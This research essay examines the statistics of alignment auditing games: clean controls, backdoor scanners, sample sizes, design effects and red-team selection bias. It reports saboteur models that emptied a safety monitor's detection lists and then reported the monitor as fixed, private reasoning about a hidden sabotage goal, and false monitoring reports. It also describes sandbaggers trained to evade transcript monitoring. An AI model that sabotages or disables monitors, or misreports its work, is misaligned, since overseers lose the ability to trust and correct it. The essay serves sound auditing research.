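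Control models also have to match the backdoored models on the right features. Hughes and colleagues found that backdoored models often became easier to talk into harmful replies even without the trigger, and they regard this as a useful warning sign. But their controls had never trained on the poisoned replies, and careless training could make a model just as easy to persuade without a backdoor. To measure how often the warning sign would cause false alarms, organisers would need a control trained on the harmful replies without the trigger.

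Researchers have faced a similar problem in testing for benchmark contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions before. One method compares a model's accuracy on published questions with its accuracy on reworded versions. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) cites an analysis in which clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original questions of one benchmark, because of the rewording alone. Without clean controls, an auditor would have wrongly concluded that all of those models were contaminated.

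To validate their method, Opoku and Banahene trained two kinds of control, one on unrelated instructions and the other on arithmetic practice that shared no questions with the test. They measured the effect of leaked questions against the arithmetic control, so that practice at arithmetic would not look like cheating. They repeated each training run with ten random seeds. The clean control's results varied about four times as much from seed to seed in one model family as in the other. A single control could easily have been unusual, so organisers need several of each kind.

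Distractors test whether the auditor can tell a strange model from a dangerous one. Since real models have many harmless oddities, a game without distractors will probably make the auditor look too reliable. But the red team in the sandbagging game chose distractors it expected to fool the blue team, and a model that nobody designed to be misleading may be easier to clear. Taylor and colleagues suggest that requiring distractors to be more obviously benign might have reduced the false alarms. A suite that included all three kinds of control, with a separate false-positive rate for each, would show a developer what the auditor tends to mistake for a fault.

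### Backdoor detectors and larger numbers of clean models

Blind games with human auditors are expensive, so they include few clean models. Backdoor researchers can test many more clean models because their detectors run automatically.

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams developed detectors and submitted them for testing on models that the organisers had withheld. The National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a public leaderboard.

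TrojAI found that a detector that works on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often fails on another, so a false-positive rate from one domain may be a poor guide to the rate in another. Weight analysis worked best on small models for which the teams had reference sets, and much less well on large models. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

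Microsoft has since built a scanner for language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner prompts a model with the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and collects the model's output under 510 different sampling settings. It then looks for recurring strings and places each one in front of ordinary prompts. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output less varied and change what it writes. The scanner ranks the strings by these signs.

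According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. This is a much better record than the blue team's in the sandbagging game, although the task was narrower. But 13 clean models is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance (0.9¹³) of raising no false alarms.

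The kind of clean model matters here too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports a low false-positive rate for a scanner tested on models "in their clean form" and again after adding backdoors. If the 13 clean models were all untouched originals, as this suggests, the result does not show how the scanner would treat a model that a company had harmlessly trained to give a fixed reply to a set phrase. Such a model might memorise the phrase and respond to it much as a poisoned one would. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

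A scanner that ranks strings will always rank one first, even on a clean model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the problem with a model that had a backdoor connected to Harry Potter. The researchers generated 512 texts to test Microsoft's premise that a poisoned model will reveal its trigger, and only one had anything to do with the backdoor. When they ranked the texts with their own scoring method, that one came second, between two meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic. This result shows why a high rank alone should not count as a detection, although it did not test Microsoft's complete scanner. Researchers need clean models to learn how high a meaningless string can score.

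Testing many strings makes false alarms harder to avoid, just as allowing ten guesses made chance hits more likely in AuditBench. One method that Hughes and colleagues tested inserts about 24,000 random tokens (words or parts of words), plus the real trigger, into prompts one at a time and measures how often the model misbehaves. Suppose each harmless token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of looking like a trigger. If the tokens were independent, the probability of at least one false alarm on a clean model would be 1 − 0.9999²⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 91%, even though the method would be right about 99.99% of harmless tokens.

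*TokenScanner* (2026) uses the largest set of matched controls among these detector studies. It tests a detector for backdoors in small add-ons that people train to change an image model's output. For each applicable type of attack, it includes 120 benign add-ons trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones, to check whether the detector was responding to the settings instead of the backdoor. Alignment auditors could use the same design, but it would take much more work, because an alignment audit takes longer than a scan and may need human reviewers.

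### When no model is certainly clean

Every false-positive rate depends on the assumption that the control models are clean, but a model can have faults that nobody planted. TrojAI researchers found "natural Trojans", which are weaknesses that arise when a model learns a false shortcut, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit them in the same way as planted Trojans. If a detector flags a control model with a natural Trojan, the result counts as a false positive even though the detector found a real weakness.

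Undetected faults in control models can inflate the measured false-positive rate considerably. Suppose an auditor flags 5% of clean models and 80% of faulty ones, and 10% of the controls have a real fault that the organisers missed. The measured false-positive rate will be 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 80%, or 12.5%, two and a half times the true rate. Organisers can reduce the error by investigating every flag on a control, but they should decide in advance what would count as a real fault. Otherwise they will be tempted to excuse any false alarm by assuming the auditor noticed something real.

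The simplest reply is to define "clean" as lacking the fault that the game is about. Organisers can establish this by leaving out whatever training instils the fault. The false-positive rate then applies only to that kind of fault, so organisers need to score accusations of it separately from other complaints about the model. This works for a planted backdoor or loyalty, but less well for a fault like flattery, which ordinary models already have to some degree.

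Auditors of a real model may also want a clean model to compare it with. In the sandbagging game, they had a trusted older Llama model that was weak enough to be a safe choice, but a weaker model is a poor standard for a stronger one. The game's clean models responded to different prompts from those that helped the trusted Llama, and Taylor and colleagues concluded that the comparison had been misleading.

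Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a panel of models instead. They catalogued the internal features that four open models share, then examined a fifth model for anything the catalogue could not explain. To test the method, they gave models harmless hidden objectives, such as promoting a fictional brand of dessert, and it ranked the planted objective first in all six runs. The method also flagged an unusual treatment of politics in Qwen-2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Wu and Che say only that Qwen-2.5 differed from the four other models on the prompts they used, and do not claim that the difference is a fault. This caution is appropriate because a harmless model from an unfamiliar developer may stand out, and a panel cannot reveal a fault that all its members share.

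Some audits can run their controls on the suspect model itself, so they don't need a clean model for comparison. In Hughes and colleagues' token test, the harmless tokens showed how much misbehaviour a meaningless string causes, and a trigger counted as found only if it stood out from them. However, Hughes and colleagues made sure that the real trigger was among the candidates, which an auditor of an unknown model could not do. Equivalent controls are also hard to find for a fault like a hidden loyalty, which may affect the model's behaviour without any trigger.

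Even a perfect set of controls may differ from the next model to be audited. Opoku and Banahene allow for this in their contamination test by assuming that the bias in their controls is within some distance *ρ* of the bias in the real benchmark. They report how the conclusion changes over a range of *ρ* values fixed in advance, without estimating *ρ* itself. A developer could treat the false-positive rate in the same way. If an auditor flagged 5% of a large set of controls, and the true rate for new clean models might be up to ten percentage points higher, the developer would plan for a false-positive rate of 15%. Choosing *ρ* requires judgement, but others can dispute the choice if the developer states it.

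A developer can sometimes act without knowing reliably whether a model is sandbagging. If training on one correct demonstration removes sandbagging and does not harm clean models, the developer can train every model this way before testing its abilities, and a false alarm does very little harm. This requires access to training and tasks with known correct answers, which outside evaluators often lack. AISI still considers detection important, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways that this training would not remove.

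## How many auditing games are needed

The five correct verdicts in the auditing game that Treutlein and colleagues published in January 2026 are the most encouraging result so far for audits like those Anthropic runs before a release. A short calculation shows how little they establish about the auditor's true error rates and how many more models it would take to narrow the uncertainty.

### Anthropic's overt-saboteur game

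One of the five models, Sonnet 4.5 Internal, was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had trained on internal company knowledge so that it would recognise Anthropic's own coding work. The other four were built from it. The two benign models were Sonnet 4.5 Internal and one trained further on documents derived from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave.

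The red team trained one of the three saboteurs on sabotage that it had elicited with instructions to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, the instructions were to introduce flaws that a monitor would miss, such as code that runs but gives wrong results. The red team also trained one of these two on documents in which Claude turns against Anthropic after seeing it commit serious safety violations. Treutlein and colleagues call all three saboteurs "overt" because nobody trained them to evade an audit. Even the two trained on subtle sabotage sometimes sabotaged openly, though they did so on less than 1% of ordinary users' coding tasks.

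Petri produced the usual 2,100 or so transcripts for each model. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and say which models were saboteurs. In one transcript, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases, so that the monitor would start but detect nothing, and reported the problem as fixed. In another, a model refused an unauthorised request, but in its private reasoning it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered whether refusing would win it more trust.

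Bowman put the probability of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and added that he "would try hard to block broad deployment". He put it below 50% for the benign models but could not rule it out, because both behaved worse than the Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic had released. In the most notable case, Sonnet 4.5 Internal was acting as a monitor and gave a clearly false report. Bowman looked for more evidence but could not substantiate any other clear sabotage by the benign models.

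Petri's overall reports and average scores identified only the saboteur that had learned to do maximum damage. Petri had almost always flagged sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed erratic misbehaviour of other kinds. Bowman recovered much of the evidence from transcripts that Petri had rated as bizarre. If the benign models had behaved as well as the released Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have identified all three saboteurs.

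Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly sabotaging the company, provided a human reviews the transcripts. They do not extend this conclusion to models that hide their sabotage or disguise it as honest mistakes.

### What five correct verdicts can show

Bowman could point to the sabotage in these three saboteurs' transcripts, so luck does not plausibly explain his success with them. But a developer needs to know how often the same audit would catch other overt saboteurs.

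If the audit catches each saboteur independently with probability *r*, it catches three out of three with probability *r*³. This is 73% if *r* is 90%, 12.5% if *r* is 50%, and 5% if *r* is 37% (the cube root of 0.05). An audit that misses nearly two-thirds of overt saboteurs would therefore still have a perfect record on three models about one time in twenty. The one-sided 95% lower bound on the detection rate is 37%, because any lower rate would make three detections out of three less than 5% likely.

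The bound on false positives works the same way. If the auditor flags clean models at a rate *f*, two clean models both pass with probability (1 − *f*)². This equals 5% when *f* is 78%, so the result is compatible with an auditor who flags more than three-quarters of clean models. The result also depends on the cut-off. Bowman's credences count as two correct passes if the cut-off is 50%, but a developer who investigated every model with a credence above 20% might have recorded a false alarm.

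When the record includes both detections and misses, the exact lower bound is the detection rate at which there would be a 5% chance of getting at least the observed number of detections. This is the Clopper–Pearson method. The table shows this bound for the overt-saboteur game and for results from earlier sections.

| Result | Observed rate | 95% bound on the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Overt saboteurs caught by Petri and Bowman** | 3 of 3 (100%) | at least 37% |
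| **Overt saboteurs caught by Petri alone** | 1 of 3 (33%) | at least 2% |
| **Clean models flagged by Bowman** | 0 of 2 (0%) | at most 78% |
| **Sandbagging models caught, phase two** | 1 of 2 (50%) | at least 3% |
| **Behaviours found by Anthropic's red-teaming agent** | 7 of 10 (70%) | at least 39% |
| **Backdoored models caught by Microsoft's scanner** | 36 of 41 (88%) | at least 76% |
| **Clean models flagged by Microsoft's scanner** | 0 of 13 (0%) | at most 21% |

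The counts alone do not show that Petri needs a human reviewer, since one detection in three is compatible with a true detection rate as high as 86%. Better evidence comes from Treutlein and colleagues, who traced how the two misses happened and found incriminating transcripts that Petri's summaries had left out.

The more familiar margin of error relies on the normal distribution and is unreliable for samples this small. For three detections out of three, it gives a margin of zero, as if the audit were certain to catch every saboteur. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) reports a related problem in planning tests for whether a model had trained on benchmark questions. Sample sizes based on a normal approximation were too small in all nine cases they checked. Simulating the actual test gave sample sizes that were large enough, and organisers could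 also use simulation when their games are too complicated for a binomial formula.

A much weaker claim is that the auditor did better than guessing. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right 1 time in 32. If the auditor knew that exactly three were saboteurs, there would be only ten possible combinations, so a random guess would succeed 1 time in 10. If the auditor knew only that both kinds of model were present, the chance would be 1 in 30.

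Bowman's credences suggest that he did not know the number. An auditor who knows there are three saboteurs should give the five models credences that add up to 300%. If three of them are above 97%, the credences for the two benign models must add up to less than 9%, and "less than 50%" would be an odd way to describe them. The figure of about 1 in 30 is therefore probably right, although the reported credences are too imprecise to be sure. Either way, beating chance is a low standard, since an auditor can do much better than guessing and still miss half of all saboteurs.

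### How many faulty models

Organisers can turn the calculation round to find how many models they need. To show that the detection rate is at least *r*, they need enough faulty models that an auditor with exactly that rate would have at most a 5% chance of catching them all:

*r*ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(*r*).

For a detection rate of 90%, this gives 28.4, which the organisers round up to 29 models. For high detection rates, 3 divided by the miss rate is a good approximation, because −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3. The organisers need more models if they allow the auditor one or two misses.

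| Detection rate to be shown | No misses | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| **95%** | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| **99%** | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The test in the first column needs the fewest models, but a good auditor will often fail it. An auditor who catches 95% of faulty models has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so about three times in four the organisers would be unable to show even a 90% rate. With 61 models and two misses allowed, the chance of passing rises to 41%. An auditor who catches 99% would pass the first test 75% of the time and the second 98%. Because a good auditor may fail only because the suite is small, organisers should expect to need either a larger suite or an auditor much better than the rate they hope to show.

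The number of games needed also depends on the confidence level. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used the same formula to check whether an AI research agent's result really depended on its experiments. They gave 96 fresh agents the same starting information without the experimental results, and none reached the target. The true success rate of such agents is therefore below 4.7% at 99% confidence, or below 3.1% at 95% confidence. An organiser who wanted 99% confidence in a 90% detection rate would need 44 faulty models caught without a miss, instead of the 29 needed for 95% confidence.

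These bounds depend only on the score, which is one objection to them. A Bayesian analysis can include other knowledge through a prior, a distribution of how plausible each detection rate was before the game. This makes little difference if the prior treats all rates as equally likely. Three detections out of three then give a 95% lower bound of 47% instead of 37%, and showing a 90% rate takes 28 models instead of 29. A more optimistic prior would reduce the number much further, but much of the conclusion would then come from the prior, which a reader who already doubted the audit would have no reason to accept.

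Only faulty models count towards these numbers. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) makes the same point about searches through large collections of documents. If 1% of the documents are relevant and an audit shows that missed relevant documents make up at most 0.5% of the collection, the search may still have missed half of the relevant documents. A suite of 300 models with only three faulty ones would be no more informative about detection than Treutlein's suite of five.

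### How many clean controls

The same arithmetic gives the number of clean models needed. To show that the false-positive rate is at most 10%, the organisers need 29 clean models with no false alarms, or 46 with one. For 5% they need 59 or 93, and for 1% they need 299 or 473.

At the pace of the overt-saboteur game, one auditor could review a suite of 58 models, 29 of each kind, in twelve sessions, or 24 hours. Showing a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would take at least 598 models and about 240 hours, which is six working weeks. If audits are this short, the main obstacle is building the models, because few organisations could build hundreds of convincingly different saboteurs. At the sandbagging game's pace of 160 person-hours for the first phase, reviewing time would also be a serious obstacle.

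When the auditor produces a score, as Petri does, the organisers can also use clean models to choose the cut-off. A simple rule is to flag a new model only if it scores higher than every clean control. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, calculate how many controls a similar rule needs for detecting AI-written text. If a new clean item is no different in kind from *m* clean controls, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(*m* + 1), ignoring ties. A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore requires at least 99 controls, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999.

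This rule needs only 99 controls, rather than 299, because its guarantee is weaker. Its false-alarm rate is 1% on average over all the sets of controls the organisers might have drawn, but a particular set may contain no unusually high scores, which makes the cut-off too low. The chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds 1% is 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%, with 99 controls and 5% with 299. A developer who will use a single cut-off for many releases needs 299.

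### What counts as an independent trial

All of these numbers depend on the trials being independent, meaning that one result does not make another more or less likely once the detection rate is known. Runs of an automated auditor on the same model are not independent trials of the auditor's ability to audit new models, because most runs will succeed if that model's secret is easy to find and most will fail if it is hard to find.

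*How to train your model organism* (2026) shows that an audit's success can depend heavily on which model is audited. Its researchers planted biases in clinical models and had an AI agent try to identify them. Some models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning when they acted on it, and others seldom did. The correlation between how often a model mentioned its bias and how often the agent identified it from the model's outputs was 0.79. A hundred audits of a model that often mentions its bias would therefore provide very little evidence about audits of one that seldom does.

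Shihab and colleagues therefore treat all of a model's answers to one benchmark question as a single outcome, however many times they sample the model. They also group near-duplicate questions together. The equivalent for alignment audits would be to treat all runs on the same planted behaviour as one cluster.

AuditBench ran its agent 896 times with each set of tools, 64 times on each of 14 behaviours. With the default tools, the agent succeeded in 60 runs on concern for animal welfare but only 17 on deference to mistaken users. If every run had had the same 35.5% chance of success, we would expect about 23 successes per behaviour, and 60 would be practically impossible.

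Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of runs in each cluster, and *ρ* is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between clusters. *ρ* is 0 if all behaviours are equally hard to find, and 1 if every run on the same behaviour has the same outcome. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of independent runs. With *m* = 64 and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 63 × 0.5 = 32.5, so the 896 runs give about as much information as 28 independent runs.

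| Intraclass correlation (*ρ*) | Design effect | Effective runs out of 896 |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 896 |
| **0.1** | 7.3 | 123 |
| **0.5** | 32.5 | 28 |
| **1** | 64 | 14 |

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the default agent also reliably identified flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion, because models display them in ordinary answers. If the agent succeeded in about 90% of runs on these three behaviours and on animal welfare, it must have averaged about 14% on the other ten to reach 35.5% overall. Differences that large give a *ρ* of about 0.5. The margin of error around 35.5% is then about 18 percentage points either way, instead of the 3 points that 896 independent runs would give. Comparisons between tools are more precise, because every tool is tested on the same behaviours.

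More runs on the same behaviours would hardly help. With *ρ* at 0.5, cutting the runs from 64 to 8 per behaviour would reduce the effective number only from 28 to 25, and unlimited runs would still give only 28. Spreading the same 896 runs over 112 behaviours, with 8 runs on each, would raise it to about 199. Sheshadri and colleagues have also released versions of their models built on Qwen 3 14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. These can be used to check whether results depend on the original model, but they have the same 14 behaviours.

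When an auditor makes no mistakes, the organisers cannot estimate *ρ*, because the results don't vary. The safest course is to count each behaviour once. A perfect score on AuditBench would then show a detection rate of at least 81%, the lower bound for finding 14 behaviours out of 14. Counting all 56 models as independent would raise the bound to 95%, but they aren't independent, because an auditor that finds a behaviour in one model is more likely than average to find it in the next.

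The three overt saboteurs were not fully independent either. They came from the same original model, and the two that Petri's summaries missed had learned from the same instructions to be subtle. If a sceptic counted those two as one kind of saboteur, Bowman's record would be two out of two, and the lower bound would fall from 37% to 22%. Bowman also reviewed all five models in one session, so he could compare their scores with each other. An auditor with only one new model would not have four similar models for comparison.

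The organisers must also decide what counts as one trial when an audit combines several attempts. Ning and colleagues treat an attempt that picks the best of several candidates as one trial, however many candidates there are. By that rule, several runs of an auditing agent count as one trial if their findings are combined into one verdict.

### Auditors as a second source of variation

A game with many models and one auditor gives a good estimate of how well that auditor performs. Another person might do much better or worse. If every auditor judges every model, the uncertainty in the average detection rate has three parts:

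variance = (variance between models)/*M* + (variance between auditors)/*A* + (remaining variance)/(*M* × *A*)

*M* is the number of models and *A* is the number of auditors. Adding models reduces the first and third parts but leaves the second unchanged. Suppose auditors' true detection rates typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points. With one auditor, the estimated detection rate for auditors in general has a standard error of at least 15 points, even if the suite contains a thousand models. With four auditors, the minimum is 7.5 points.

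If the same person will carry out every future audit, the developer needs to know only that person's detection rate, not how much auditors vary. This may be a reasonable defence of Treutlein's design, since Bowman also works on the real audits. But his detection rate might not apply to a colleague who took over, or to an audit with a new version of Petri.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it nearly impossible to recruit enough human experts for statistically meaningful results, and auditors can't replay a game once they know the answers. Organisers can get more data from the auditors they have by giving the same models to several of them separately and revealing the answers only after everyone has finished. They can also withhold results between games, so that auditors don't learn the red team's habits from one suite's answers and use that knowledge on the next.

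Automated agents can repeat a game, but they are imperfect substitutes for people. Bricken, Wang and colleagues report that their agents sometimes failed in ways a human would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation. The agents' detection rates therefore do not apply to human teams.

Agents don't remember earlier runs, but their developers can use what they learned from those runs to improve them. Bricken and colleagues improved their investigating agent on the same game they used to test it, and they warn that this may make its score unrepresentative. Sheshadri and colleagues refined their auditing tools on 12 models covering six of the 14 behaviours, and they included those models in the overall scores. Only the other eight behaviours played no part in refining the tools. A perfect score on those eight would show a detection rate of at least 69%.

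### Fixing the number of games in advance

The exact bounds are valid only if the organisers decide how many models to test without looking at the results. Suppose they plan to show a detection rate of 90% with 29 faulty models. If the auditor misses one, they add models until they reach 46, because the table allows one miss in 46, and after a second miss they continue to 61. Each test is valid on its own because a 90% auditor has less than a 5% chance of passing it. But extending the test gives the auditor more chances to pass. The chance of passing at some point is 7% with one extension and 9% with two, so the organisers would be claiming more confidence than they have.

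Organisers can keep the option to continue an auditing game if they plan for it. Mandap and colleagues divide the permitted error among all the checks a screening procedure might make, and fix the division before seeing any scores. In an auditing game with two planned checks, each could be allowed a 2.5% chance of error. The organisers would stop after 36 faulty models if the auditor had missed none, or continue to 54 and accept one miss. The total chance of wrongly concluding that the detection rate exceeds 90% is then at most 5%. The first check needs seven more models, and the second eight more, than if it were the only one planned.

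Choosing which games to report causes the same problem. If a developer ran three separate series of 29 games and published only the best, an auditor with a 90% detection rate would have a 13% chance of producing at least one perfect series. Ning and colleagues' protocol prevents this by assigning each audit a share of the permitted error before it begins. An audit uses up its share once it starts, even if nobody finishes it. Three series would then share the 5%, and in each one the auditor would need to detect 39 faulty models without a miss.

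Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also require researchers to fix the procedure and the rule for judging it before they examine the results that will certify it. Researchers may use other data to improve the procedure beforehand. For an alignment audit, this means keeping one set of models for developing tools and another, with different behaviours, for the final test. A developer who changes the auditing agent after seeing its mistakes on the final set needs a new final set.

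A useful public plan would specify the number of faulty and clean models, the number of auditors, which behaviours count as separate clusters, the credence at which a model counts as flagged, the stopping rule, and how to treat models that drop out. Withdrawing a model before the auditors begin is harmless. If a game breaks down afterwards, the organisers may be tempted to discard it when the auditor is doing badly and repair it when the auditor is doing well. Counting every unfinished audit of a faulty model as a miss, and every unfinished audit of a clean model as a false alarm, removes that temptation, although the resulting bounds may make the auditor look worse than it is.

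## How the red team's advantage affects the results

The bounds in the previous section depend on how the organisers obtained their test models. If an auditor catches 29 faulty models out of 29, the detection rate is at least 90% for the population from which the organisers drew those models at random. But there is no stock of known misaligned models to draw from, so a red team decides which faults to build and how. It may choose faults it expects the blue team to miss, or ones it knows how to make.

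A detection rate therefore depends on both the audit and the models it is tested on. The same audit would have a different rate against a different red team, and neither rate may match the one for faults that arise when a developer trains a commercial model.

### Why more games of the same kind do not help

Suppose faulty models fall into two groups. Group A models developed their fault during short, concentrated extra training, and an audit catches 90% of them. Group B models developed theirs gradually during ordinary training, and the same audit catches only 20% of them. The red team knows how to make only group A models.

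| Group A models audited | Detected | 95% lower bound for group A | True rate for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **30** | 27 | 76% | 20% |
| **300** | 270 | 87% | 20% |
| **3,000** | 2,700 | 89% | 20% |

After 3,000 games the organisers know the detection rate for group A to within about a percentage point, but they have learned nothing about group B. If a share *b* of real faulty models belongs to group B, the detection rate in use is 90% − 70% × *b*. That is 83% if *b* is a tenth, 55% if it is a half, and 20% if it is 1. The games give no information about *b* either, so the rate in use could be anywhere from 20% to 90%, whether the organisers run 30 games or 3,000.

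Selection bias, unlike sampling error, does not shrink as the sample grows. Reporting the rate for the weakest group in the suite would not help with this bias, because the weakest group overall is missing from the suite.

The previous section's point about clusters also applies here. If a developer wants to know how an audit would perform on a fault that arose in a new way, the number of independent trials is roughly the number of ways the organisers produced faults. AuditBench has 56 models but uses only two ways. If an audit has been tested on *k* ways of producing a fault, and the next is no different in kind, the probability that the next will be the hardest so far is 1/(*k* + 1), which is one in three after two ways and one in eight after seven. Assuming that the next way is no different in kind is generous, because researchers use methods they can carry out in a few days, and a developer's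 training may run for months.

### The advantages on each side

A red team knows the common auditing methods and can build its models to evade them. In the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues let the red team train its models against the kind of transcript monitoring it expected the blue team to use. One sandbagger in the trial game had made obviously deliberate mistakes, so the red team switched to a more convincing imitation of weakness. The blue team had to develop most of its methods before it saw the final models, so the red team could make its design choices last.

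The red team also picked the tests. It chose difficult programming and science tasks because mistakes on them look natural. It included tic-tac-toe partly because the small trusted Llama model scored 97% on it, better than some much larger models. An honest large model would therefore seem to be holding back. The red team had also finished its work by the time the blue team's 160 hours began.

Other features of a game help the blue team. The rules usually restrict the red team. In the sandbagging game, for example, the red team could not train its models to defeat detectors that read their internals, but a malicious developer would have no such restriction. The blue team also knows that some of the models are probably faulty, so it has reason to keep looking, while an auditor whose last ten models all seemed clean may stop sooner.

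A less obvious advantage comes from the red team's need to prove that each fault took hold, which limits it to faults that it can bring out in its own tests. If a fault were hidden so well that the red team could not make it appear, the team would conclude that the training had failed and discard the model. The passwords in the sandbagging game reduced this problem, but Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore to full performance than one that underperforms for reasons of its own.

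### Traces left by narrow training

Red teams usually instil a fault by fine-tuning a model on examples that all concern that fault. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, measured how much this training reveals about the fault. They ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in its internal activity over the first few words. They translated this difference into the words it most resembled, and also amplified it while the model was writing. One model had learned false facts about baking. With the difference amplified, it began to write about a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

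The test used 33 models, built from seven original models of very different sizes. An AI agent that had these readings and could send five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the test models. The best agent without the readings identified it for 39%, even though it could send 50 prompts. With the readings and no prompts, the figure was 82%. The criterion was lenient, since for the false facts an agent only had to name the topic. The agent that scored 91% gave a detailed and largely correct account for 30% of the models.

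Ordinary chat training left few or no such traces. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, because every training example shares a theme and the model does better on them by keeping that theme active all the time. When they mixed an equal amount of unrelated web text into the training data, no agent could reliably identify even the topic, although some models also learned the false facts less well. An audit that relied on these readings could therefore go from excellent to useless if the red team prepared its data differently.

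Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that mixing unrelated data into training has an inconsistent effect on how hard a model's quirk is to find. They gave small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often, because a quirk that appears more often is easier to find however the model acquired it. In eight comparisons on one type of model, mixing made the quirk substantially harder to find in two, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four.

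Two other changes had clearer effects. When the researchers worked the quirk into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards, the models were usually among the hardest to interpret. They also trained a second generation of clean models on the first generation's answers. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, led to the right quirk in 41.1% of cases for the first generation and 16.3% for the second. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults that enter earlier in training to be even harder to detect, because their traces would be more spread out. They have not tested this, and their models were too small to have sophisticated faults.

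Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the fault. *How to train your model organism* re-examined 80 test models that an earlier project had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as when to buy a car. The models scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means that a judge cannot tell a model's written reasoning from the original model's. An auditor might do well with such models by noticing that something is wrong with them.

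The same study suggests that undamaged models are not always harder to audit, so organisers may not be able to use the amount of damage to estimate how far a detection rate is inflated. The researchers audited 163 clinical models three times each, looking for a planted bias about the patient's race, sex or age. Among the models with the racial bias, the reasoning and internals of those that had kept more of their medical accuracy revealed more about the bias. Among the models with the bias about sex, the internals of those that had kept more of their general conversational quality revealed less. The researchers stress that these are correlations, but the results are reason enough not to correct a detection rate with a single measure of realism.

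### The argument for a lower bound

A defender of auditing games could accept all this and reply that a determined red team makes the result too pessimistic, which is the safe direction. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The red team looked for the faults that this audit would find hardest to detect, and built the best it could.
2. A real fault is no harder for the audit to find than the hardest kind the red team built.
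3. The audit of the real model follows the same procedure, with at least as much access, time and information.
4. The game included enough models of the hardest kind to establish the audit's detection rate on them.

The audit will therefore catch real faults at least as often as it caught the hardest kind in the game. As with the weakest group in a suite, there is no guarantee that it will match its average rate in the game.

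The argument is valid, so its value depends on whether its premises are true. The first premise is false for the overt-saboteur game, since Treutlein's red team deliberately did not train its saboteurs to evade an audit. That premise is closer to true for the sandbagging game, but Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models cannot cover the full range of strategies open to a red team. The hardest-to-detect fault that three or four people devised under a set of rules may be much easier to detect than the hardest one available. The third premise fails whenever the blue team knows something that a real auditor would not, such as what kind of fault to look for.

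The fourth premise is a problem for developers because the perfect score comes from a game in which the red team held back. In the sandbagging game, where the red team tried hardest, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers in the final phase, which gives a lower bound of 3%. A developer therefore cannot use the perfect score as evidence of how well an audit would work against a determined opponent.

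By the same reasoning, the false-positive rate from an adversarial game could be an upper limit on the rate in real audits, because the red team chose distractors it expected to mislead the auditors. This would likewise require that no harmless oddity in a real model be more misleading than the worst distractor in the game.

There are arguments for and against the second premise, but no game can establish it, because the premise compares the red team's models with real faults that nobody has found.

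### Why a real fault could be harder to find

The models in published games are mostly smaller or older than the ones developers now need to audit, and their faults tend to be habits that training put there directly. A more capable model might work out on its own how to conceal a fault, and change its approach during the audit. Taylor and colleagues mention, for example, that a real sandbagger might actively resist attempts to restore its performance. Developers can also use more capable auditors, but results from the older games don't show whether these auditors keep pace with the models.

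The studies of narrow training give a second reason. A real fault may come from thousands of slightly mistaken rewards scattered throughout training. In that case, auditors could not find it by comparing the model before and after any single training stage, and they would have no telltale documents like those in Anthropic's 2025 game.

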